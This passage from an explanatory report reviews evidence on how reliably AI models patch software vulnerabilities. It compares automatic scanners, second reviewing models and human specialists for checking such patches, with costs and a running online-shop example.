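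1Password chose difficult flaws and gave the models wrong guidance in some runs, so the 26% rate does not apply to ordinary flaws. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a rate of 31% with correct guidance and 15% with incorrect guidance. TechRadar reported 65% with correct guidance, so it is unclear how much correct guidance helps.

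The grading was also unreliable. The two models graded the patches, and their grades matched the researchers' judgement only 65.9% of the time. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile critique, highlights a serious example from the paper. For one Linux vulnerability, 248 of 783 patches repeated a mistake from the maintainers' first fix, and the graders caught only 24 of them. Missed mistakes like these make the patches look better than they were, so the true success rate may be below 26%.

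That Linux mistake also shows that people write faulty fixes. The study had no human comparison group, so it cannot show whether specialists would have done better on the same six flaws.

Patches can be more reliable when engineers supervise them. Exame reports that Trail of Bits found 21 regressions (new faults caused by a change) in more than 130 accepted changes from Patch the Planet. Sixteen of these affected how the software worked, and none broke a security protection. Trail of Bits was assessing its own work, but its results are better evidence about supervised patches than 1Password's.

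*Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025), an older comparison of AI and human patches, is now mainly of historical interest. It used more than 20,000 problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems from GitHub. Llama 3.3 introduced 185 new vulnerabilities, and human developers introduced 20. Two of the three agents in a smaller test ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even Llama introduced fewer than one vulnerability per 100 problems, though automatic scanners counted the vulnerabilities and would have missed some.

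### Scanners, second models and specialists

A team can check a change with an automatic scanner, a second AI model or a human specialist. They have different strengths:

| Check | Good at catching | Likely to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic scanner | Known insecure patterns, such as a query open to SQL injection | A missing rule about who may see a record | Little per change, plus time spent on false alarms |
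| Second model | Logic errors, especially when someone has written down the rule | Unstated rules and mistakes that both models tend to make | Computing time and sorting through its reports |
| Specialist | Patches that treat a symptom or don't fit the design | Subtle errors, especially in a long queue of reviews | Hours or days of scarce expert time |

A scanner needs so few resources that it can run on every change. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had four Claude models write short Python programs and then repair them. Repairs guided by a reviewing model's comments reduced scanner findings by 42%, and adding the scanners' own results raised the reduction to 57%. The second figure overstates the improvement, because the same scanners supplied the hints and measured the outcome. Between 15% and 22% of repairs introduced a new type of finding, so the scanner should run again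 after each repair.

GitHub's Agentic Autofix reruns the scan and the project's tests after a fix. OpenAI's tools can review a change before a team accepts it and test whether a patch blocks the original attack, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026). Repeating the original attack is useful, but it would not reveal the shop's unprotected spreadsheet download.

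A second model could find the download if instructed to look for every place that uses the same function. It can also catch flaws the first agent missed while writing, since agents can often find their own mistakes when asked to review them. Models are cheap to run. In 1Password's tests, one attempt to write and check a patch cost $2.11 with ChatGPT 5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. At a success rate of 26%, a correct patch would cost roughly $10, but someone would still have to work out which of about four attempts was correct.

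Using more models also creates more reports to sort. The software company Okta used two models in four review processes on hundreds of its projects. Okta's *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (2026) says that the different processes tended to find different types of flaw, but also led to duplicate reports, extra work for staff and possibly more false alarms.

Specialists are hardest to replace when the right answer depends on what a project is for. For example, curl's maintainer could reject a plausible report because it did not describe a real vulnerability in that program. But specialists are scarce, and an agent can produce patches much faster than they can read them.

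In Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix* (2026), GitHub vice-president Marcelo Oliveira advises teams to remove duplicates and then start with flaws that attackers are exploiting, that attackers can reach in the running program, or that affect important systems. GitHub takes responsibility for the quality of the fixes it suggests, but the customer decides which ones to accept.

For the online shop, this could mean scanning every change and having a second model compare it with a written list of access rules. A specialist would review changes to logins, permissions and code that handles outside input. For the sales report, the specialist should look first at where the agent put the region check, because the original test passes whether the check protects one page or all the data.
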